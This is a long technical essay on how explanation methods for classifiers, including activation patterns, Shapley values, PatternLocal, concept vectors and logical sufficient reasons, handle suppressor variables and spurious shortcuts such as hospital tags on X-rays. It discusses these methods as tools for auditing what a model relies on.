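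If the noise has a variance of 0.8 in the patch and 0.5 in the corner, with a correlation of 0.8, its covariance is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.506. The best possible classifier subtracts the corner from the patch to remove the shared noise. Its weights on the patch and corner are proportional to (1, −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5)), or about (1, −1.01). Using both features raises accuracy to 97%, from 87% with the patch alone.

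To get the pattern, one needs the covariance matrix of the features. The label adds its own variance of 1 to the patch, which makes 1.8, and adds nothing to the corner:

- patch: 1.8 × 1 + 0.506 × (−1.012) = 1.29
- corner: 0.506 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.012) = 0

So the pattern is (1.29, 0). Dividing it by the variance of the output, which is also 1.29, gives (1, 0), the label's coefficients in the two features.

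The corner, which helps only by cancelling noise, is a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues suggest that suppressors are common. For instance, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will use age to correct for that rise. In photographs, the lighting or the weather could also be a suppressor.

Haufe and colleagues doubt that it has a clear meaning to say the model "uses" the corner. They give an even simpler example, in which *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂ and the model adds the two features to recover *y*. If something in the world raises *x*₂ by one, *x*₁ falls by one and the output stays the same. But if an auditor raises *x*₂ by one in the data file and leaves *x*₁ alone, the output rises by one. Both observations are correct, but they concern different interventions.

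The second kind defines reliance, and it can matter in practice. Suppose a new hospital's scanner produces as much noise as before in the corner and the patch, but the noise in the two regions is no longer the same. The two-feature model's accuracy falls from 97% to 81%, below the 87% of the model that doesn't use the corner. An auditor could have foreseen this risk from the weight of −1.01, but not from the pattern's zero.

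### The statistical association property

Haufe and colleagues are more worried about the opposite mistake, where a reader sees a high score for the corner and concludes that it has something to do with the disease. They therefore want explanation methods to have the *statistical association property*. A method has it if a (statistically significant) non-zero score for a feature always means that the feature is associated with the true label:

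*x*ⱼ gets a non-zero score ⇒ *x*ⱼ and *y* are statistically dependent

The implication holds in only one direction. A method that scores every feature zero also has the property, so the property limits one kind of false alarm but not misses. It also concerns the true label rather than the model's output.

Most popular methods lack this property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for each method's output on the two-feature data. With the numbers above and the weight vector scaled to length 1, the formulas give the following results.

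| Method | What it measures | Patch | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Change in output per unit of the feature | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Pixel flipping | Extra squared error after removing the feature | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | Extra squared error after shuffling the feature | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Counterfactual | Smallest change that takes the input (1, 0) to the decision boundary | −0.49 | 0.50 |
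| Activation pattern | Covariance with the output | 0.91 | 0 |

LIME fits a local linear model, so here it recovers the weights. Integrated gradients, SHAP and partial dependence plots (which show the average output for each value of a feature) also give the corner a non-zero score, as do layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition, which pass a score backwards through a network layer by layer. The methods that give the corner exactly zero are the pattern, FIRM (which measures how much the expected output varies with a feature), the closely related marginal plots, and a version of Shapley values based on the share of variance explained. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues point out that all of these use the correlations in the training data, whereas the others rely mainly on the model.

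Keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. The ratio of the two weights depends on the ratio of the noise levels, and a corner with less noise needs a larger weight to cancel the same noise in the patch. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues constructed a case in which the suppressor has more than twice the weight of the only informative feature.

In an earlier test of the same point, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels. The label affected two blobs, in the upper left and lower left. A distractor unrelated to the label affected the upper left blob and a third blob in the upper right, so a classifier could use the upper right to remove the distractor from the upper left. They trained linear classifiers and scored each explanation by how well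 it ranked the label's pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even when the classifiers were nearly perfect, LIME and permutation importance stayed around 0.6, and Anchors also did badly. The pattern and FIRM came close to 1. Some methods gave more importance to the upper right blob, which doesn't predict the label on its own, than to the lower left blob, which predicts it without interference from the distractor.

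An auditor needs to read these scores differently because the researchers counted any importance in the upper right as an error, even though the classifiers relied on that region to remove the distractor. A method could therefore lose points for correctly identifying what the classifiers relied on.

Haufe and colleagues still give a good argument that auditors should care about association. Suppose a hiring model has a non-zero weight on the applicant's sex. The model may be using sex as a predictor, or it may be using it to remove a sex-related distortion from another feature, such as a test score, which makes its output *less* dependent on sex. The weight alone doesn't show which. An auditor who rejects the model because of this weight is right that it relies on sex, but may be wrong to reject it. Similarly, a doctor could distrust a good diagnostic model because an explanation highlights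 a feature that doctors know is unrelated to the disease.

### Features that the model ignores

The pattern can also mislead, by flagging a feature that the model doesn't use. With the same two features and weights (1, 0), the model uses only the patch, but the pattern is (1.8, 0.51), which gives the corner a nonzero value.

In this case the corner isn't associated with the label either, so the pattern itself can violate the statistical association property. The pattern gave the corner a zero earlier only because the other model had cancelled the shared noise completely. If a model leaves the noise in its output, that output covaries with the corner. Haufe and colleagues claim only that the pattern and its successors have the property "under well-defined conditions".

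The invented X-ray data from the first section give a case closer to an audit. A model that calls an image diseased exactly when it shows a lesion has a weight of 1 for the lesion and 0 for everything else. The covariances with its output are:

| Feature | Weight | Pattern | Pattern divided by the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 1 | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| Hospital tag | 0 | 0.085 | 0.94 |
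| Adult | 0 | 0.028 | 0.31 |

The last column is the feature's frequency among the images the model classifies as diseased minus its frequency among the others, which for adults is 98% minus 67%. The pattern is therefore a characteristic description minus the background rate. It scores adulthood well below the tag, as an auditor would want, but it also gives the tag almost as high a score as the lesion in a model that ignores the tag.

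Wilming, Budding and colleagues suggest taking the intersection of the features that matter to the model and the features associated with the label. That seems sensible for spurious features, which by definition predict the label in the training data and do harm only if the model relies on them. The intersection drops both the tag in the model that ignores it and the corner in the model that subtracts it. It would also hide the corner from an auditor who wants to know what will break at a new hospital, so it is safer to keep the two lists and compare them:

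| | Covaries with the output | Does not covary with the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-zero weight** | The model relies on a feature that is typical of its class | Suppressor, as with the corner |
| **Zero weight** | Bystander, as with the tag here | Neither |

Only the top row is reliance, and the pattern alone can't separate the top row from the bottom one.

### True to the model or true to the data

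The same disagreement has split researchers who use Shapley values, the game-theoretic scores behind SHAP. To calculate one, imagine revealing the features of an input one at a time and recording how much each changes the expected output. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. The difficulty is what to expect of the features that are still hidden. There are two main answers:

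- *Interventional* values fill in the hidden features at random from the data, regardless of the features already revealed.
- *Conditional* (or observational) values fill them in from inputs that match the revealed features, so they keep the correlations in the data.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional values should depend on the application, since interventional values are "true to the model" and conditional values are "true to the data". *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats the problem as a causal one and argues for interventional values, on the grounds that the conditional version is flawed.

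The two invented models from the first section give the same output on all 1,000 X-rays. One classifies an image as diseased based on the lesion alone, while the other also requires the hospital tag if the lesion is small. For an image with a small lesion and a tag, both models output 1. The average output is 0.10, which leaves 0.90 to divide between the two features.

| | Lesion, interventional | Tag, interventional | Lesion, conditional | Tag, conditional |
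|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that ignores the tag | 0.90 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.425 |
| Model that needs the tag | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.425 |

The conditional value of the tag is 0.425, the average of what it adds when revealed before and after the lesion. If the tag is revealed first, it raises the expected output from 0.10 to 0.95, an increase of 0.85, because both models classify 95 of the 100 tagged images as diseased. If it is revealed second, it adds nothing, because the lesion has already raised the expected output to 1. For the model that needs the tag, the interventional value is 0.45, averaged in the same way. Revealing the tag first adds nothing, since most images have no lesion, and revealing it second raises the expected output from 0.10 to 1.

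The best argument for interventional values in an audit is that conditional values average the model's outputs only over inputs like those in the data, so two models that agree on the data get the same conditional values even if they rely on different features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which discusses the same choice for fairness audits, describes the interventional version as crediting only features that the model uses.

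Defenders of conditional values can reply that the 0.45 comes from images with a small lesion and no tag, which the data don't contain. If such images never occur in practice either, the difference between the models is hypothetical. Wilming, Budding and colleagues argue more generally that altered inputs outside the data distribution give limited insight into how a model behaves in its intended use. With real images, many altered inputs combine features that can't occur together, and a network's output on them may be close to arbitrary.

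Conditional values can also reveal differences between groups that interventional values miss. Suppose a hiring model ignores the applicant's sex but relies on a hobby that almost only men list. The interventional value for sex is zero, but the auditor can see from the nonzero conditional value that the model's decisions differ by sex, which may be what the audit is meant to detect.

I would not call this a draw when the question is reliance, but rather a difference in the questions.

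Interventional values are better than conditional ones for finding out what a model relies on, provided the auditor checks whether the altered inputs are realistic. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) recommends interventional values for sparse models and conditional values for models with highly correlated inputs. But an auditor who followed this advice would use conditional values in exactly the cases where they can't distinguish a feature the model uses from a correlated one it ignores.

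Being true to the data doesn't bring the statistical association property, either. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues show that the conditional value of a suppressor is generally non-zero, and that it even depends on the value of the other feature. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that measuring the importance of several features together needs causal context, which neither version includes. (Researchers who define explanations in logic have separate objections to Shapley values.)

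### PatternLocal

A neural network has no single set of weights to multiply by a covariance matrix. Gjølbye and colleagues get around this by calculating a pattern separately for each input. Their method, PatternLocal, works in three steps:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour around one input, using LIME or a similar method. For images, the features can be pixels or superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels.
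2. Apply this linear model to the training data, giving more weight to examples that are close to the input.
3. Score each feature by its weighted covariance with the linear model's output, divided by the variance of that output plus a small constant for stability.

The third step uses the linear model's output instead of the true label, because the label would explain the task and not the network.

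Their small example has two signals, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and a distractor *d*. The features are *x*₁ = *s*₁ + *d*, *x*₂ = *s*₂ − *d* and *x*₃ = *d*, and the label depends on whether the two signals have the same sign. At the input (1, 2, 0), the local weights are proportional to (2, 1, −1), so the suppressor *x*₃ has half the weight of *x*₁ in magnitude. The covariance of *x*₃ with the local output is proportional to *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so *x*₃ has a zero entry in the local pattern, which is proportional to (2, 1, 0).

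This calculation assumes that the features covary near the input as they do in the whole dataset. In a very small neighbourhood, the data would instead be spread equally in all directions, with no correlations, and the pattern would turn back into the weights. Whether PatternLocal gives a characteristic or a discriminative explanation therefore depends partly on the size of the neighbourhood.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested the method on XAI-TRIS, which has 40,000 synthetic images of 64 by 64 pixels for each task. Each image contains Tetris-like shapes on a noisy background. In the simplest task, one of two shapes appears in a fixed place. In the second, both appear and the class depends on the combination of their signs. In the third, the shapes move and rotate. The noise is either independent from pixel to pixel or smoothed, and smoothing turns background pixels into suppressors. All the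 networks were more than 90% accurate.

PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods on most versions of the two harder tasks. When the researchers replaced independent noise with smoothed noise in the second task, every method except PatternLocal got worse. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, PatternLocal did no better than two simple edge detectors and sometimes did worse. Edge detectors don't use the network, so a good score on this task shows that a method finds the shapes but gives little evidence about what the network relies on.

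The second test used 7,500 brain scans of healthy people with three to five artificial lesions in each. A network had to tell regular lesions from irregular ones. The table gives the effort needed to move the importance scores onto the lesions and the share of importance that falls outside them. Lower is better for both. Gjølbye and colleagues calculated each measure first for all scores and then for only those above 0.9 on a scale up to 1.

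| Method | Effort, all scores | Effort, top scores | Share outside, all scores | Share outside, top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |
| Plain gradient | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.933 | 0.804 |
| Sobel edge detector | 0.137 | 0.276 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

With all scores included, PatternLocal performed worse than every gradient method and both edge detectors. It had the best effort result only when the researchers kept just the top scores. Even then, integrated gradients placed less importance outside the lesions, though this varied greatly between images. PatternLocal improved on LIME, the method it starts from, and highlighted an average of 2.5 superpixels per scan, compared with 4.5 for LIME.

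The researchers also tuned the methods' settings, including the size of PatternLocal's neighbourhood, on validation images for which they knew the correct explanation, which an auditor of a real model would not know. PatternLocal needs training data near the input and images that are aligned with each other, which is true of brain scans but not of holiday photographs.

### Pattern-based concept vectors

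Concept activation vectors involve the same choice. The direction of a concept is usually the set of weights of a linear classifier. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call this a filter and propose a pattern instead, which is the covariance of each activation with the concept label, divided by the label's variance. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average activation without it.

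A model with two activations and weights (1, −1) illustrates the difference between the pattern and the filter. The concept points in the direction (1, 1), so adding it changes the output by 1 − 1 = 0, and a correct test should find that the model is insensitive to it. The pattern gives this answer at every angle of the background noise. The filter tilts away from the concept to cancel the noise, so the sensitivity it gives depends on the noise's angle.

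For more realistic tests, Pahde and colleagues added known artifacts to medical images. They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. They also brightened 20% of the images from one age group in a set of 12,611 hand X-rays. Because they could make the same image with and without the artifact, they knew the true direction of the change inside the network. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image network, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the filter was, but the filter better separated images with the artifact from those without it.

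They also generated cartoon birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a certain beak or wing, with all other parts random. A network can only succeed by using that part, so a test that doesn't detect it is wrong. In the standard concept test, a score of 0.5 means that a step towards the concept has no consistent effect on the class score. The scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested when the test used patterns, but only in ResNet18 when it used filters.

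Finally, they used the vectors to repair networks by training them further with a penalty on sensitivity to the artifact's direction. The table shows accuracy on test images that all contain the artifact. The middle column lists the best result from four kinds of filter.

| Artifact and network | Before repair | Best filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp, VGG16 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Timestamp, ResNet18 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
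| Timestamp, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Brightness, VGG16 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Brightness, ResNet18 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Brightness, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The pattern-based repair did better in five of the six cases, but it sometimes had drawbacks. For example, ResNet18's accuracy on clean skin images fell from 0.84 to 0.76 after the repair.

The results are weaker for artifacts that were already in the skin images. For VGG16, the pattern raised accuracy on images with a pasted-in band-aid from 0.75 to 0.79, and the best filters raised it to 0.78. On images with rulers, the pattern raised accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79, and the best filters raised it to 0.77. On images with skin-marker ink, accuracy stayed at 0.75 with every method. For EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-based repair lowered accuracy on images with band-aids from 0.82 to 0.79. Pahde and colleagues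 attribute the small differences for band-aids partly to how little the artifact affected some networks before the repair, and partly to errors in automatically cutting out and pasting real artifacts.

A difference of averages also includes whatever else tends to accompany the concept. If band-aids appear mostly on children's skin, the "band-aid" direction will partly be a "child" direction. This is the same tag problem, but inside a network. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work.

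The concept test by Pahde and colleagues works well because it combines characteristic and discriminative explanations. The pattern describes how the network represents the artifact, and the gradient of the class score measures whether the network responds to it. Neither step identifies which artifact to look for. Pahde and colleagues knew theirs in advance, but tests are harder when the auditor doesn't know the shortcut.

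## Evidence from logic: minimal reasons and complete reasons

A concept test only helps an auditor who already suspects a particular concept. Researchers in formal explainability instead treat a classifier as a function over every possible combination of feature values, including combinations that no dataset contains, and work out which features its output depends on. Two models that agree on 1,000 X-rays but differ on other inputs can therefore get different explanations.

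### Why, and why not

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, compare two ways of explaining the output *f*(v) that a model gives for an input v:

- A minimal sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, is a set of features *S* such that *f*(x) = *f*(v) for every input x that agrees with v on *S*.
- A minimal contrastive explanation is a set of features *C* such that *f*(x) ≠ *f*(v) for some input x that agrees with v on everything outside *C*.

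"Minimal" means that no feature can be dropped from the set. A sufficient reason is similar to an anchor but stricter, because it must hold for all inputs, not just 95% of altered ones.

The model in the earlier example classifies an X-ray as diseased if it shows a lesion or a hospital tag. If an image has both, either one is enough to guarantee the output, so the minimal sufficient reasons are {lesion} and {tag}. Changing the output requires removing both, so the only contrastive explanation is {lesion, tag}. A tool that returns only one short reason may return {lesion}, which is correct but omits the tag.

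Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the minimal sufficient reasons and the contrastive explanations determine each other. Each minimal sufficient reason is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, meaning that it shares at least one feature with every one of them and would no longer do so if any feature were removed. The same holds in reverse. A sufficient reason and a contrastive explanation must overlap because otherwise one could hold the first fixed while changing the second, and the output would have to both stay the same and change.

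If the model instead requires a lesion *and* a tag, the only sufficient reason is {lesion, tag}, and the contrastive explanations are {lesion} and {tag}. A single contrastive explanation can now omit the tag. Asking for one explanation of each kind reveals the tag in both of these models, but not in every model. Suppose a lesion is enough for a model's prediction, and so is a tag on an adult's X-ray. For an adult with both a lesion and a tag, a tool could correctly return the sufficient reason {lesion} and the contrastive explanation {lesion, adult}, neither of which includes the tag.

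Even specialists overlook sufficient reasons. Ignatiev and colleagues use an example of a decision tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text. The tree predicts "skips" for long texts, and "reads" for short texts if the thread is new, or if it is old and the author is known. For a short text in a new thread by a known author, they give {short, new thread} as the only sufficient reason. But {short, known author} is also sufficient, because the tree then predicts "reads" for old and new threads alike. The tree doesn't test the author when the thread is new, so anyone who follows the path will miss that feature.

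### The complete reason

In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) join all the minimal sufficient reasons for a decision with "or", so they don't have to choose among them, and call the result the complete reason. For the image with a lesion and a tag, the complete reason under the first model is "lesion or tag".

Darwiche and Hirth use it to test for bias. Protected features are those a decision should not depend on. A decision is biased if changing only protected features can change it, and they prove that this happens exactly when *every* sufficient reason for the decision contains a protected feature. A classifier is biased if at least one of its decisions is, which happens exactly when *some* sufficient reason for *some* decision contains a protected feature.

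In their example, a college admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for admitting her are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}. The decision is unbiased because the first reason contains no protected feature. But the second includes hometown, which is protected, and this proves that the college will treat some other pair of applicants differently because of their hometowns.

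The X-ray with a lesion and a tag has the same structure if we treat the tag as protected. Erasing the tag from this image would not reveal that the model relies on tags, but the reason {tag} proves it, without anyone having to find an image with a tag and no lesion. Darwiche and Hirth also define "even if" statements that would be useful in an audit report, such as "the model would call this image diseased even if it had no lesion, because it has the tag."

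The test needs all the sufficient reasons, but some algorithms miss some of them. Suppose two rules fully describe when a model outputs "diseased" for an image: "new scanner and lesion" and "old scanner and tag". For a new-scanner image with both a lesion and a tag, {lesion, tag} is also a sufficient reason, since the output would be "diseased" whichever scanner took the image. Darwiche and Hirth use an abstract formula of this form to point out that an algorithm which keeps only enough rules to cover the class may never produce this third rule. Rule-learning methods that keep only enough rules to cover a class have the same problem.

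### Relevant and necessary features

An auditor who is worried about one feature can check its role in a decision without listing the reasons. The feature is *relevant* to the decision if it is in at least one minimal sufficient reason and *necessary* if it is in all of them. In the "lesion or tag" example, both features are relevant and neither is necessary.

*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) connects these definitions to reliance. It proves that a feature is necessary for a decision exactly when changing that feature alone can change the output, which is what reliance means for a single input. It also proves that three statements are equivalent: the feature is relevant to some decision, it is necessary for some decision, and changing it alone changes the output for some input. So if the tag is relevant to even one decision, the model relies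 on it for at least one input.

Necessity is cheap to check. The auditor runs the model once for each value the feature can take, so the check works on a neural network of any size as long as the feature has few values. Relevance is much harder to establish:

- For decision trees, there are fast algorithms. A tree's prediction can have exponentially many sufficient reasons, but *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to find all its contrastive explanations in polynomial time. A feature is in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in some contrastive one, so the second list is enough.
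- For monotonic classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the class, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in every case.
- For random forests, boosted trees and neural networks, they place it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a class of problems that may be harder still. The algorithm has to search for a set of features and, for each candidate set, search again for an input that shows the set is not sufficient.

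A feature that is irrelevant to one decision can still affect others. The model from the first section calls an X-ray diseased if it shows a large lesion, or a small lesion and a tag. For an image with a large lesion and a tag, the only sufficient reason is {large lesion}, so the tag is irrelevant. For an image with a small lesion and a tag, the tag is necessary. Of the 95 tagged images that this model calls diseased, 55 have a large lesion, so an auditor who analyses one of the 95 at random has a better than even chance of finding no sign that the model uses the tag, even with the complete reason.

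### Rules for the whole class

The same tools can describe a class rather than a single decision. Darwiche (2023), in *Logic for Explainable AI*, represents each class by a formula that is true of exactly the inputs the model assigns to it. An implicant is a combination of conditions that implies the formula, so it is a discriminative rule with a confidence of 1 over all possible inputs. An implicate is a condition that the formula implies, possibly with an "or" in it, so it is a characteristic rule with a confidence of 1. Either is prime if it can't be made simpler without becoming false. Here are the prime implicants and implicates for three simple models:

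| The model calls an X-ray diseased if it shows | Discriminative rules (prime implicants) | Characteristic rules (prime implicates) |
|---|---|---|
| a lesion | lesion | lesion |
| a lesion and a tag | lesion and tag | lesion; tag |
| a lesion or a tag | lesion; tag | lesion or tag |

Each characteristic rule of one class is the contrapositive of a discriminative rule of the other. For example, "if there is no lesion and no tag, the class is healthy" is equivalent to "if the class is diseased, there is a lesion or a tag".

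A function depends on a feature exactly when that feature is in one of its prime implicants, a standard result that Darwiche and Hirth also use. The same is true of prime implicates, because the complete list of either kind defines the same function. Either complete list therefore contains every feature the model relies on and no others, so features can be missed only if the list is shortened.

This characteristic description differs from the one an auditor gets from data. The first row of the table omits the tag, even though 95 of the 100 images that the model calls diseased have one, because an image with a lesion and no tag is possible and the model would call it diseased too. The specific boundary of a version space, by contrast, keeps whatever the observed positives share. If the formula covered only images that occur, and every lesion in them came with a tag, the tag would again be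 an implicate and the description would again show association.

When a feature has more than two values, Darwiche's *general reason* for a decision can include sets of values as well as the exact value in the input. In one of his examples, a classifier diagnoses a patient who has diabetes and blood type A. An ordinary sufficient reason is "diabetes and type A", while the general one is "diabetes and type A or B", which reveals more of the classifier's rule.

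General reasons still explain one decision, but they can reveal a feature that ordinary reasons leave out. For the image with a large lesion and a tag, under the model that needs a tag only for small lesions, the complete reason is "large lesion". The general reason is "large lesion, or a lesion of either size and a tag", but Darwiche then keeps only the parts that use a minimal set of features, and calls these the general sufficient reasons. The first part uses only the lesion, while the second uses the lesion and the tag, so this step removes the second part and the tag no longer appears.

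### Shapley scores for irrelevant features

Logicians have used relevance to attack Shapley values. In *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), Marques-Silva and Huang give a model with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. The only sufficient reason for this output is that the last three features are 0, so the first is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley score is 0.17, the largest in magnitude, while each of the other three scores −0.12.

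They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs. The percentages of functions are theirs, and the percentages of decisions follow from their counts.

| Disagreement | Functions with at least one case | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
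| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes/no features.

The problem in the first row is less serious for an audit. Marques-Silva and Huang use averages that weight all inputs equally, so a feature that never affects the output always scores zero. A non-zero score therefore shows that the model relies on the feature for at least some inputs. In their example, if the fourth feature is 1 and the other three are 0, changing the first feature changes the output. The score of 0.17 is misleading about one decision, but it gives an auditor a good reason to look at the first feature.

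The zeros are a more serious problem. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two features. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on whether the second is 0 or 1. When both features are 1, changing the first alone moves the output from 1 to 1.5, and changing the second alone does nothing. The Shapley score of the first feature is nevertheless zero:

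- Revealed first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1.
- Revealed second, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1.

The two contributions cancel. The second feature scores 0.25. An auditor who trusted these scores would miss the only feature the output relies on at this input.

The critics discuss several replies that defenders could make. One is that the sign of a score matters, since the irrelevant feature in the four-feature example has a positive score although the output is 0. Marques-Silva and Huang answer that the feature plays no part in setting the output to 0 or in changing it. Another reply is that real models have continuous inputs and outputs, but Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same problem. They also quote researchers who defend SHAP by its record of useful discoveries and its more than 34,000 citations. Citations don't rebut a counterexample,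 but useful discoveries would be some evidence that bad cases are rare in practice, though only if someone had checked the scores independently.

Earlier comparisons were more favorable to SHAP. Ignatiev and colleagues, including Marques-Silva, reported a strong correlation between SHAP's explanations and contrastive ones. Capdevielle and Cifuentes scored each feature by the number of possible inputs for which it is necessary, which directly measures how much the model relies on it. They compared these scores with average SHAP scores for decision trees on three datasets. Both measures always ranked the same feature first for the housing and bike-rental data. They never did for the census data, though their top three features still overlapped almost completely. Averaging over many inputs may hide errors in SHAP's explanations of single decisions, but an auditor of a whole model usually wants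 the average.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the errors to using the model's expected output as the value of a set of features in the Shapley formula. The proposed repair keeps the formula but gives a set the value 1 if it is sufficient for the decision and 0 if not. The first feature in the two-feature example then scores 1 and the second scores 0. In the "lesion or tag" example, the lesion and the tag score 0.5 each. Irrelevant features always score 0, so for the model that needs the tag only when the lesion is small, the tag would still score 0 on an image with a large lesion.

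### How large a model exact methods can handle

Logical explanations are practical to compute for decision trees of moderate size. Capdevielle and Cifuentes trained trees with up to 900 leaves and finished all their experiments in under ten minutes on an ordinary laptop, although they had to group numerical values into at most six ranges. Darwiche and Hirth's algorithm computes the complete reason in linear time, but it needs a logical circuit equivalent to the model, and producing that circuit can be difficult.

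Neural networks are much harder to explain this way. Darwiche shows a sufficient reason for a network that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. If three particular pixels are white, the network labels the image 0, whatever the other 253 pixels look like. Most of the images this reason covers are noise, and an auditor looking for a hospital tag would need features larger than pixels.

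As of 2026, advocates of exact methods don't apply them in full to complex models. For these models, Létoffé and colleagues use only a sample of inputs, which can be training data or generated inputs, to check whether a set of features is sufficient. They compared their corrected scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using the same samples for both. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the two rankings of the top five features was 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers and 0.00 for a network that recognises handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the smallest datasets. The comparison shows that the two scores differ, but not which one captures more of what a network relies on.

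Sampling also loses the main advantage of the logical approach. If the sample is the 1,000 X-rays from the first section, every image with a small lesion is diseased, so {small lesion} counts as a sufficient reason even for the model that also needs the tag. The tag alone is not sufficient, because five tagged images are healthy. The tag therefore appears in no minimal reason for any diseased image, and its corrected score is zero for all of them. The method could detect the tag only if the sample included an image with a small lesion and no tag.

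## Experiments with shortcuts planted in image and text classifiers

Because nobody can list all the reasons behind a large network's decisions, researchers can test an explanation method by training a network to rely on a feature they choose and checking whether the explanation reveals it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with three kinds of explanation in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* and got discouraging results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) still lists their finding among the evidence that critics cite against post hoc explanations. The finding concerns the methods available in 2022 and has since had at least one direct reply.

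### Tag, stripe and blur

Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether she would discover this from the usual explanations.

The experiments used three tasks: sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, the researchers added a signal to the training images of one class. The signal was a tag (for example, the letters "MGH" on hand X-rays from before puberty), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They describe the tag and the stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible.

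To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they defined a *spurious score*. They added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model did not assign to the altered class. The score is the proportion of these images that the model then assigned to the altered class. They called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

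This tests reliance directly, but it can miss a feature that matters only in combination with another. The invented model that needs a tag when the lesion is small would score 0, because the healthy X-rays in that sample have no lesions, so adding a tag to them changes nothing. The cut-offs also leave out models with moderate reliance. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) instead varies the share of dog images in the training data that have a coloured patch, from 0% to 100% in 17 steps.

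### What the attribution maps showed

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which identical images score 1. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known signal:** the spurious model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high value is good.
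- **Cause for concern:** the spurious model's map of an untagged image, against the normal model's map of the same image. A high value is bad, because an engineer who sees only untagged images would notice nothing odd.
- **False alarm:** the normal model's map of a tagged image, against the spurious model's map of it. A high value is bad. A variant compares the normal model's map with the ideal map instead.

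The table gives their results for the tag. Each cell lists hands, knees and dogs in that order. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals as it passes the gradient back through the network.

| Method | Known signal | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm, ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65, 0.51, 0.71 | 0.37, 0.32, 0.42 | 0.51, 0.46, 0.59 | 0.56, 0.42, 0.76 |
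| SmoothGrad | 0.66, 0.49, 0.76 | 0.39, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.47, 0.64 | 0.53, 0.48, 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67, 0.47, 0.79 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.39 | 0.53, 0.45, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.77 |
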